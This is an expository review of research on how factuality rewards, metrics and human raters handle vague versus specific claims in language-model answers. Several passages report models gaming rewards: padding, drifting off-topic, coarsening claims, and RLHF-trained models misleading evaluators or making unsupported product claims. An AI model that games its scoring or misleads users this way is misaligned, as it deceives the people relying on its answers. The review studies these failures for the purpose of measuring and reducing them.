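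During training, a program marks each fact on the list as stated correctly, contradicted or missing. Suppose an answer states six of eleven facts correctly, contradicts one and omits four. Its recall reward is 6/11, or 55%, and its precision reward is 6/7, or 86%. A third reward, for truthfulness, uses a small model to estimate how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, including claims that aren't on the list. Leaving out a listed fact now lowers the recall reward, and a digression doesn't raise it unless it was common enough in the base model's own answers to be included on the list.

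Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on these rewards. They measured recall as the number of supported claims divided by a fixed target, capped at 1. The target was 32 claims for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact, two sets of questions that call for long answers.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
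| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision and nearly halved recall on LongWiki. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model becoming more accurate by stating fewer facts. On LongFact, the same reward raised recall slightly, but the judge preferred the base model's answers. On the hard Factory prompts, recall barely changed, from 0.239 to 0.243, and the win rate was only 15.3%. Chen and colleagues' precision reward also made answers worse without reducing the number of supported claims.

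Precision and recall both rose on both sets with either kind of reward. The 94.6% win rate is less impressive than it looks, because it was against a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions and was working from ten examples.

Li and colleagues argue that using FActScore as a reward consistently lowers recall. Their reinforcement learning results are more mixed, with recall falling from 0.661 to 0.532 on LongWiki but rising slightly on LongFact and Factory.

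Li and colleagues also tried adding a simple reward for the number of claims, starting from a model that already gave short answers. The LongFact win rate rose from 29.6% with FActScore alone to 70.3%. In Chen and colleagues' study, the detail reward had lowered the win rate. Different judging criteria may explain the contradiction. Li and colleagues had answers ranked by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favours a longer list of facts, while Chen and colleagues had them judged on how well they followed the instruction. The starting models also differed, and a terse model has more to gain from additional claims.

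### What the claim counts can't detect

These experiments measure information by counting supported claims, so a claim that gives only the decade of an event counts as much as one that gives the year. A judge comparing two fluent answers might not notice the difference either. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain in precision came from coarser claims. Chen and colleagues' remark about "more general" statements is the most direct evidence of a shift toward coarser claims, but they based it on reading answers and gave no count.

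Finer-grained rewards don't fill this gap by themselves. Ordinary preference pairs train a model to imitate everything in the better answer, including its errors. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labeling each sentence, so that the model learns only from the correct facts in the preferred answer and the incorrect content in the rejected one. However, the method still counts a correct generality as a correct fact, so it doesn't push the model to be more specific.

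Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence of a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence supports a precise sentence with probability p and otherwise contradicts it, the sentence's expected score is 2p − 1. A vague sentence that the evidence can't settle scores 0, which is better whenever p is below 1/2. A safe generality that the evidence supports scores 1, the same as a correct exact date.

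## Do human readers and raters notice vagueness, and do they penalise it?

Developers also train models on people's judgments, and a person might notice the difference between a safe generality and an exact date even if an automatic reward does not. Readers can find little to mark wrong in a vague claim, but they usually ask a question to learn something, and they often prefer answers that are detailed and sound confident. The experiments suggest that whether readers penalise vagueness depends a lot on what they already know and on what the researchers ask them.

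### Preferring a narrow estimate that is wrong

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. "Graininess" is their word for how coarse an estimate is. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, and the estimates included 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Respondents learned the correct answer, 159. Only the wide estimate contained it, but 90% said the narrow one was better.

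Yaniv and Foster's *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990) describes a study in which respondents imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for quick figures. For federal education spending in 1987, one aide said $20 to 40 billion and the other said $18 to 20 billion. The correct figure was $22.5 billion. Respondents chose which aide they would rather consult in future, and their choices across many such pairs matched the predictions of a simple model.

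The model measures an error against the precision that the speaker claimed. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, give the formula:

normalised error = (t − m) / g

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the estimate and g is its width. The two UN estimates have midpoints of 145 and 175, which miss the true value by 14 and 16 countries. Dividing by their widths of 10 and 250 gives absolute errors of 1.4 and about 0.06. The wide estimate is far more accurate by this measure but far less informative, and the model adds the two considerations together. People prefer the narrow estimate when its extra information outweighs its larger normalised error.

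Readers should stop preferring a precise estimate when its error is large compared with the precision it claims. An estimate of 130 to 132 members misses the truth by 14 times its width, while 120 to 140 misses by only about 1.5 times its width, although their midpoints are almost the same. A reader who compares error with width penalizes both uninformative answers and falsely precise ones, and gives some credit for a near miss. None of the scoring rules for the composer's birthday did all of that.

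The UN example is an extreme case, though. A range of 50 to 300 is so wide that it hardly counts as an answer, and its midpoint was no closer to the truth than the narrow estimate's midpoint. Respondents also knew the correct answer when they chose. People reading a chatbot's answer usually don't know it, so they can see how informative the chatbot's answer is but not how far off it is.

Yaniv and Foster think this difference in timing also affects the people who make estimates. Listeners can appreciate an informative estimate immediately, but they can't give credit for accuracy until they learn the answer. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and only 43% of the ranges did. The median respondent would have had to make their ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. These respondents were therefore much less vague than the instructions called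 for.

Precise wording can also make an estimate more convincing without adding any information. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* that consumers consider an estimate in finer units more precise and have more confidence in it. Readers may therefore trust a model's estimate more when it is written as "365 days" than as "one year", regardless of how accurate it is.

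### Generic statements that seem personal

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people will accept very general statements as accurate. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) reports a classroom experiment in which 39 psychology students filled out a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", taken largely from a newsstand astrology book.

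The 39 students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.3, and 34 students gave it a 4 or a 5. They also marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average. All but one accepted the statement about being self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Even generalities from an astrology book can fail, as the claim about Kang Ji-hwan's donations did.

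The students also trusted the questionnaire itself. All but one rated it 4 or 5, although their answers had no effect on the sketch they received. These ratings were not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted. The student most critical of the sketch accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings of a sketch are more likely to mislead than judgments of its individual statements.

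Later researchers named this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, and replicated it many times. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed this work in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and disputed the idea that the effect shows gullibility. Many of the statements fit the people who accept them, and a reader with nothing to compare them with has little reason to object. People would be much less likely to accept a specific falsehood, such as that they have one brown eye and one grey eye.

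Whether raters report vagueness also depends on what they are asked. In a 1977 study that Dickson and Kelly describe, people rated a general sketch as accurate but, when asked directly, did not say that it described them as unique individuals. In a 1984 study, people rated generic sketches as more accurate than genuine test results but less individual. A question about accuracy alone would not have shown that they had noticed the vagueness. TruthfulQA's human evaluators scored truth and information separately, so they could mark an answer as true but uninformative.

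These experiments are only partial evidence about chatbots. People were judging descriptions of themselves, and they accepted flattering ones more readily. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birth year can easily see when the answer doesn't contain one. An open-ended request, such as for a biography of a stranger, is a closer parallel because the reader doesn't know which facts to expect.

### Making false details vague

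In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested that case with 148 employees of one company. They used eight ChatGPT biographies of people the participants were unlikely to know, all of which Min and colleagues' annotators had checked for FActScore. The biographies averaged 34 atomic claims, of which 43% were false.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the text. The first was the original. The second highlighted the false parts, and the third highlighted the true parts. The fourth replaced the false parts with "[..]", and the fifth replaced them with vaguer wording, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". A language model wrote the vague replacements, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

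Participants played a journalist writing about the person. They read four biographies, with a link to the Wikipedia article for each, and rated their quality. They also judged whether one statement about each person was correct. At the end, a six-item questionnaire measured how trustworthy they found the AI system. These are the averages, with all ratings out of 5:

| Version | Trust | Statements judged correctly | Perceived correctness | Perceived completeness |
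|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 3.78 | 3.43 |

Trust was significantly higher when the false parts were removed or made vague than in the other three versions. The vague version scored 0.65 points higher on trust than the original, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Do and Geyer report a partial eta squared (the share of the variation remaining after accounting for other factors that the choice of version explains) of 0.14 for trust, 0.12 for correct judgments and 0.20 for perceived correctness.

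The improvement in judgment is less certain than it looks in the table. Both hiding strategies did significantly better than highlighting the false parts, but not significantly better than the original text. Participants' stated desire to use the system again didn't differ significantly either.

The extra trust was at least partly deserved, because the new versions contained fewer errors. More worryingly, readers didn't seem to miss the lost information. Their ratings for relevance, conciseness, completeness and coherence didn't differ significantly between versions. The version with visible gaps had the lowest average for completeness, at 3.07, while the vague version was almost level with the original. With about 30 people per version, the study could have missed a real difference, but the pattern suggests that readers are less likely to notice lost information when a vague phrase replaces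 it than when a gap is left.

Do and Geyer's suggested explanation is that participants knew almost nothing about these people (their average familiarity was 1.05 on a five-point scale), so they couldn't tell whether something important was missing. Participants also didn't open the Wikipedia link more often for the vague version (56% of tasks) than for the original (58%).

The experiment also made vagueness look better than it would in practice. Human annotators had identified the errors, so the researchers made only false claims vague. A model estimating its own reliability would also make some true claims vague. No participant saw a biography whose correct details had been made vague, so the experiment did not test whether readers penalize vagueness that removes correct information. The results give little reason to expect that readers who don't know the subject would penalize it.

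### Do wrong answers come with a warning?

Outside an experiment, readers aren't shown which parts of an answer are false, so they have to judge from the wording. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" are the most obvious clue. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how useful that clue is. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, once in full and once with the subject left out. For example, they asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of and, in the incomplete version, which tribe "this chief" belonged to.

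The models answered nearly all the complete questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the subject was missing, they asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, and 52.0% of the answers they did give were wrong. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or identified the person the model had assumed was meant.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% were classed as unhedged, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Most of these were plain statements, and very few used strong words such as "definitely". Some included weaker qualifiers such as "likely" or "generally".

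Hedges gave some indication of whether an answer was wrong. They appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones, and 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Sadi and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well wording separates wrong answers from correct ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less certain wording than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The models scored 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

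The score is low mainly because most pairs are ties. If we count only whether an answer contains a hedge, the wrong answer alone would be hedged in about 22% of pairs and the correct answer alone in about 8%. In the other 70%, both answers or neither would be hedged, so hedging would not help the reader choose between them.

The study covers short answers from open-weight models instructed to be accurate and concise. It did not test human readers or examine coarsening. It found that these models seldom hedged doubtful answers. Their usual fault was unsupported confidence, so a reader who distrusted only hedged answers would have accepted most of the errors.

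### Training on what people prefer

Dickson and Kelly's review contains an early warning about learning from readers' approval. Clients may praise a clinician for a vague personality description that they find accurate, and some studies found that they praised such descriptions more than accurate, specific ones. A clinician who learns from this praise would write vaguer descriptions.

Language models are also trained on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training could make the language model vaguer if people prefer vague answers, or if the reward model wrongly predicts that they do.

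Most of the known biases in human ratings favour answers that look substantial. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote between chatbots' answers, warns that longer and more confident answers may win even when the information is no better, and that some users may vote without reading both answers. It doesn't measure either effect. Even a preference for longer answers wouldn't show whether raters penalise vagueness, since a model can fill a long answer with dates or with generalities.

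In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that the reward model can introduce a preference for vagueness. They had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. One version made specific claims, and the other made many broad ones. In their illustration, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

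Three people and four reward models judged each pair of answers. The reward models chose the vague answer much more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. General-purpose language models used as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did.

This is an odd result, because *OffsetBias* found that automatic judges give extra credit to numbers, citations and technical terms.

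*OffsetBias* (2024), a study of biases in automatic judges, calls this concreteness bias. The two findings are compatible if these judges reward answers that look thorough, since a model can make an answer look thorough with either impressive details or broad coverage. Bharadwaj and colleagues' vague answers covered more points as well as being less specific, so we can't tell from the test whether the reward models preferred the broader coverage or the vagueness.

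Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models' bias toward vague answers may come from the training data, because vague statements are harder to falsify and people therefore penalize them less. They also retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the biased answer was the rejected one. Across vagueness and four other biases, this reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. They tested only the reward models, not language models trained with them.

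Two other studies did examine the trained models, and both found that their answers became more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that models trained on a reward based on human judgment learned to convince evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Models trained instead on a reward that used the correct answers did become more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On question answering, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". The study measured persuasion, though, which can come from invented detail as easily as from vagueness.

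Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. When the researchers gave the assistant no information about a feature the customer wanted, the original model expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time and claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time. After training, it expressed uncertainty 9.7% of the time and made the unsupported claim 84.5% of the time.

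The same study comes closest to showing that preference training makes answers vaguer. Liang and colleagues use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, and they include empty rhetoric and weasel words, such as "many experts say". They report that RLHF made bullshit worse overall, and they highlight paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. A language model did the labelling. It agreed with the majority of human annotators 70% to 90% of the time, but the annotators agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Evidently, people find it hard to tell when a text is empty, except in obvious cases.

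Labels like these can detect an increase in evasive phrases, but not the replacement of a year with a decade. None of these studies compared how specific a model's claims about the same facts were before and after preference training. We can therefore only infer that such training makes claims less specific, because reward models favour vague answers and readers may not miss the lost detail. The shopping experiment is direct evidence that it can also have the opposite effect.

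## Do recall and relevance checks remove the incentive?

If readers seldom notice that a detail is missing, the penalty for vagueness has to come from the score. Most attempts to add this penalty combine factual precision with a measure of how much the answer covers. This stops a model from scoring well with a single safe sentence, but it does much less to penalize a long answer made up of vague claims.

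### A quota of supported facts

Wei and colleagues proposed the most common remedy, called F1@K, in the 2024 paper that introduced SAFE. Measuring factual recall properly requires a list of everything the answer should contain. Nobody can write such a list for most open-ended questions, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes in restating their reasoning. Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the list with a fixed target, K, which Li and colleagues describe as the number of supported facts that a user wants. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported:

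precision P = S/T

recall R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The three answers below are scored with K = 20.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct claims out of 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 30 correct claims out of 40 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 20 trivial claims, all true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

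Precision alone would rank the five-claim answer above the detailed one. F1@20 reverses that ranking because it also rewards the number of supported claims, up to twenty. However, the answer with twenty trivial claims still gets a perfect score, because F1@K penalizes answers for being short but not for being vague.

F1@K penalizes brevity heavily. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, FAITH's three-word biographies had the highest precision but an F1@K of 0.037, a tenth of the untrained model's 0.370.

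The formula also changes which claims are worth including. While S is no larger than K, it simplifies to 2S/(K + T). Adding a claim with probability p of passing then raises the expected score when:

p > S/(K + T)

The right-hand side is half the current F1@K, so it can't exceed 1/2. Suppose a biography of the composer from the earlier examples has ten claims. Nine are supported, and none yet covers when he was born.

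| Added to the biography | Expected precision | Expected F1@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 0.600 |
| "12 May 1843" (probability 0.30) | 84.5% | 0.600 |
| "1843" (0.80) | 89.1% | 0.632 |
| "The nineteenth century" (0.99) | 90.8% | 0.645 |

Under plain precision, the model did better to leave out the year than to include it. F1@20 removes this incentive to omit a fact that is probably right, because the model now does better to include the year. But there is still an incentive to replace the year with the century, which scores higher.

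Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further. An extra claim then helps only if it is more likely to pass than the answer's average claim, so the incentive to make vague claims returns.

### Choosing K

Researchers have used very different values of K. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that the compared models make on each dataset, and Amatya and colleagues followed this approach with values of 20 and 19. FactAlign used 100.

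When K is high, a model can raise its expected score by adding claims that are probably false. In Amatya and colleagues' test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model FactAlign started from, made about 46 claims per answer, 31 of them supported. With K = 100, adding a claim to such an answer raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being supported is above 31/146, or about 0.21.

FactAlign uses this score to decide which answers to train on. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training on a small model, the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. This is the result we would expect from the arithmetic, but the researchers left out part of the original training data, so K may not be the cause.

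Chen and colleagues reject K. They argue that the median doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer should contain, and note that without the cap at 1, recall can exceed 100%. They call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report the number of supported claims instead. A raw count avoids having to choose K, but like F1@K, it treats coarse and precise claims alike.

Amatya and colleagues kept F1@K but measured how much it depends on the choice of K. They scored the same answers with K set to the median claim count from each of five pools of models, which gave values from 5 to 29 for biographies. The untrained model's score fell from 0.442 at the lowest K to 0.331 at the highest. The six models ranked in the same order on biographies at every K.

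The K of 5 came from a pool that included five versions of FAITH. Adding terse models lowers the median, and so the standard for every model in the comparison. FAITH scored 0.034 at K = 29 and 0.164 at K = 5. Adding just one more model to the pool would have raised K from 20 to 23 and eliminated the only significant gain for FactGRPO, Chen and colleagues' method.

The cap can also hide a loss of detail. The untrained model averaged 12.0 supported claims per biography, but its average recall of 0.472 corresponds to only 9.4 claims out of 20. The other 2.6 were above the cap and didn't count. FactGRPO averaged 10.1 supported claims, of which 9.3 counted. It gave almost two fewer supported claims per biography, which a reader who wanted a full account of a famous person would have noticed, but its recall hardly changed and its F1@K rose from 0.370 to 0.383.

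K is easy to justify when the task fixes the number of facts. In one setting of *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, the model receives a list of claims and must write a text containing all of them and nothing else, so K is the length of the list. Open-ended questions have no such list, and evaluations such as *FactCorrector* (2026) still use the general formula.

### Filtering out irrelevant claims

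F1@K counts every supported fact, so a model can reach K facts by writing about something other than what it was asked. Amatya and colleagues give several examples from their first FactGRPO run, which had no relevance term in the reward. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it moved on to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. These answers scored 0.84 and 0.67 out of 1 for factuality.

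They therefore gave no credit for supported claims that a language model had labeled irrelevant to the request. Among the models that wrote long answers, this lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual requests. On general requests, FactGRPO fell from the highest precision, at 62.4%, to a tie for last place among those models, at 47.1%.

These drops are upper limits, because the human audit found that the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed. If the same error rate applied throughout, the untrained model's drop of 12.7 points on general requests would shrink to about 7. This figure is rough because the audit sample wasn't representative of ordinary answers. The annotators were also told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, which would tend to make the filter look more accurate than it is.

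People also find it hard to judge which claims are relevant. The annotators gave the same relevance label to 84% of the claims they both judged. A fact about a musician's hometown might be useful background or a digression, depending on how much the reader wants to know.

Even a perfect relevance filter would keep most vague claims. Under the audit's rules, any fact about a person's life, education or career is relevant to a biography, so "She worked in several fields" passes as a fact about Anna Koval's career. The filter would remove the account of immigration law from the Leon Wildes answer, but it would keep a string of generalities about Wildes himself. It would also keep repetitions. In one biography from the FactAlign model, VeriScore gave credit twice for the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, stated in almost identical words. Core, the filter for generic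 and duplicate claims, would remove the repetition but not the vague claim about Koval's career.

### Recall against a list of facts

A vague claim should score worse when the answer is checked against a list of specific facts it ought to contain. *Beyond Precision* describes a way to build such a list automatically. A program retrieves documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for one of the broader question sets, and a language model extracts short facts from them. The program merges duplicates, and then a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 on relevance to the question and on salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic.

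The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them into an importance score. It can then keep only the most important facts. Plain recall is the share of listed facts that the answer covers. The weighted version is:

weighted recall = importance of the covered facts / importance of all listed facts

Suppose the list for the composer has two facts. His birth date gets 5 for both relevance and salience, so its importance is 1 + 1 = 2. The street he lived on gets 3 and 2, so its importance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An answer that gives only the street has a plain recall of 50%, but a weighted recall of 0.75/2.75, or 27%.

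The judge is instructed to count a fact as covered only if a careful reader who had nothing but the answer would be confident that the fact was true. A vague claim such as "born in the nineteenth century" is compatible with a birth on 12 May 1843 but doesn't establish it, so it doesn't count as covering it. The extraction prompt also helps, because it is limited to specific facts and excludes "general statements that apply to many things". A model that writes generalities should therefore match few of the listed facts.

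In principle, this check deals with vagueness better than the others so far. However, *Beyond Precision* doesn't test how reliably the judge applies the rule to coarse claims, and a lenient judge could still accept "the 1840s" as close enough.

Strictness has a cost of its own, because the year earns no more recall than the century. Suppose the composer's biography has nine supported claims out of ten and covers five of ten listed facts, which include his full birth date. Combining precision and plain recall by the harmonic mean gives these expected scores:

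| Added to the biography | Expected F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.643 |
| "12 May 1843" (0.30) | 0.651 |
| "1843" (0.80) | 0.640 |
| "The nineteenth century" (0.99) | 0.645 |

The model now scores best by giving the full date, even though that date is probably wrong. Giving only the year scores lowest, below saying nothing. A strict list pushes the model toward a specific guess, as an exact-match test does, but less strongly because precision still affects the score.

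*Beyond Precision* applied the method to six models, all small or old by current standards. These are the results for three of them on biographies and on LongFact, a set of broader questions.

| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 5.0% | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 9.1% | 38.6% | 42.6% |
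| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% | 10.9% | 28.6% | 44.4% |

On LongFact, Gemini made about eight claims for every fact on the list, and GPT-4o-mini made about five. Gemini covered slightly more of the list but had much lower precision. Counting claims would have made Gemini look far more informative than it was.

The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. This was true of all six models on biographies, but three had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The precision figures for biographies are also very low. Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% for the same Llama model with web searches and 14.0% with Wikipedia articles, so the paper's figure of 8.0% may partly reflect how little evidence the program retrieved. If the retrieved documents are incomplete, the list of facts used to measure recall will be too, and an answer gets no recall credit for a true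 and important fact missing from the list.

The models covered the few facts rated most important more reliably than the full list, so they were more likely to omit details than essentials.

### Weighting claims by importance

Importance matters for precision too, because one wrong claim can ruin an answer in which everything else is right. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether existing scores reflect this. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then produce two edited versions of every answer, one with the most important information removed and one with it made false. For example, the normal answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of begins with a sentence placing him among the Apache. The "missing" version drops that sentence, and the "wrong" version changes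 the first "Apache" to "Sioux".

They also proposed a set of measures called VITAL. A language model reads the question and labels each claim in the answer as vital, okay or less important, without considering whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. VITAL recall uses a separate list of vital facts extracted from source documents, and measures how many of them the answer supports. For questions with a single answer, the averages were:

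| Measure | Normal | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of all listed facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Removing the answer to the question from responses left FActScore almost unchanged, even though the edit removed more than intended and cut the average number of claims from 22.4 to 16.9. A response can therefore lose about a quarter of its claims, including the one the user asked for, with almost no penalty.

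VITAL precision detects when an answer's key information is false but not when it is missing. An answer that never addresses the question may contain no vital claims, so it has none to get wrong. Wanner and colleagues also measured the share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim. Removing the key information lowered that share from 45.0% to 42.2%, so the evasive answers scored slightly better. Weighting precision by importance therefore doesn't remove the reward for evasion, which only the recall measures penalize.

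Even VITAL recall was much worse at detecting missing information in answers to open-ended requests, such as biographies. It fell from 40.9% to 29.9% when key information was missing, compared with a drop of 25 points for single-answer questions. Among normal answers, 87.2% already lacked at least one vital fact, and the share rose only to 91.2% for those missing key information. Wanner and colleagues explain that a biography has no obvious most important fact. Readers might disagree about whether a birthplace matters more than an occupation, and a long list of vital facts makes it easy for any answer to miss one. Readers are also least likely to notice omissions in answers to open-ended requests.

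None of the edits made a fact less specific. An answer that said Geronimo belonged to "an Indigenous people of the Southwest" could count as making a supported vital claim, so it might get a perfect VITAL precision score. For recall, the judge can label a listed fact as supported, partially supported or not supported. The strict scoring that Wanner and colleagues chose for their recall of all listed facts gives no credit for partial support, so a less specific claim should get no credit there, as in *Beyond Precision*. Testing this would require only one more edited version of each answer.

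### When recall is the only reward

A developer who rewards recall alone to prevent omissions will get padded answers. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Eat Your Precision*, which looks at training with rubrics, or lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This is a form of recall, so extra text can raise the reward and seldom lowers it.

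They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts. Its answers nearly quadrupled in length and satisfied more criteria, but a GPT-5.4 judge chose them over the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against errors, barely helped.

| Reward | Rubric recall | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate |
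|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK, their alternative, adds a precision term. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and decides which units help to meet each criterion. Each criterion is worth one point, which its matching units share equally. If five sentences all give the composer's century, each gets only a fifth of the point for his date of birth. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and a unit counts toward precision only if its total credit reaches the threshold and everything in it is correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and rubric recall.

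When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean of precision and recall with a simple average, precision rose slightly to 55.3% but recall fell to 26.2%. A simple average lets high precision make up for low recall more than a harmonic mean does.

The gains were smaller on science prompts, where coverage training had done less damage. The win rate rose from 38.6% with the coverage reward to 61.5% with FORK. The method also depends on judging which sentences are necessary, which seems to be hard for graders, as in Amatya and colleagues' audit. When Ryu and colleagues asked the training grader directly whether each sentence was necessary, its answers correlated at only 0.53 with those of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. They introduced the credit system to get around this. In a test on 40 answers, they could delete about 40% of the sentences, starting with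 those the system rated least necessary, with almost no loss of recall.

FORK works well against padding but may still favour coarse sentences. A sentence with three independent details, each 90% likely to be right, has only a 73% chance of being entirely correct. A vaguer sentence might have a 99% chance and can still get credit if it contributes to a criterion. The recall term can stop the model from choosing the vaguer sentence, but this depends on the criterion's wording. An answer that gives only the century might meet the criterion "States when the composer was born" but should not meet "gives the composer's birth date as 12 May 1843".

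### Eligibility checks

Another approach is to reject evasive answers before scoring them. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in December 2024, gives a model a long document and a request to answer from it. Language model judges first decide whether the answer adequately addresses the request. An answer that doesn't gets no credit, however accurate it is. An answer that does counts as correct only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support.

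An eligibility check handles the worst cases without a list of facts or a value of K. It would reject most of the tautologies that Jiang and colleagues trained models to write, as well as the garden-design answer that FactGRPO gave for Diego Suarez.

But the check has a single pass mark. Once an answer has passed, more detail doesn't raise its score, and each additional claim could introduce an error that fails the whole answer. The best strategy is to say just enough to be eligible. How vague the answer can be depends on the judge's standard for an adequate answer, which may be quite low for a request like "summarize this report".

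### What OpenAI reports

Published error rates are easier to interpret when the developer also reports how much the model generated. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting relevance-aware scores with claim counts and abstention rates, much as Min and colleagues did in 2023.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, doesn't follow this practice in its section on hallucinations. OpenAI tested the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The card names two measures, neither of which is a count of claims. The first is whether the new answer contains any error, and the second is whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones.

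Both measures can improve if a model says less. An answer with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error, and the simplest way to avoid repeating a wrong date is to leave the date out. Astra may well have become more accurate, but these measures can't distinguish that from a change in how much it asserts. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy made a broader complaint in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

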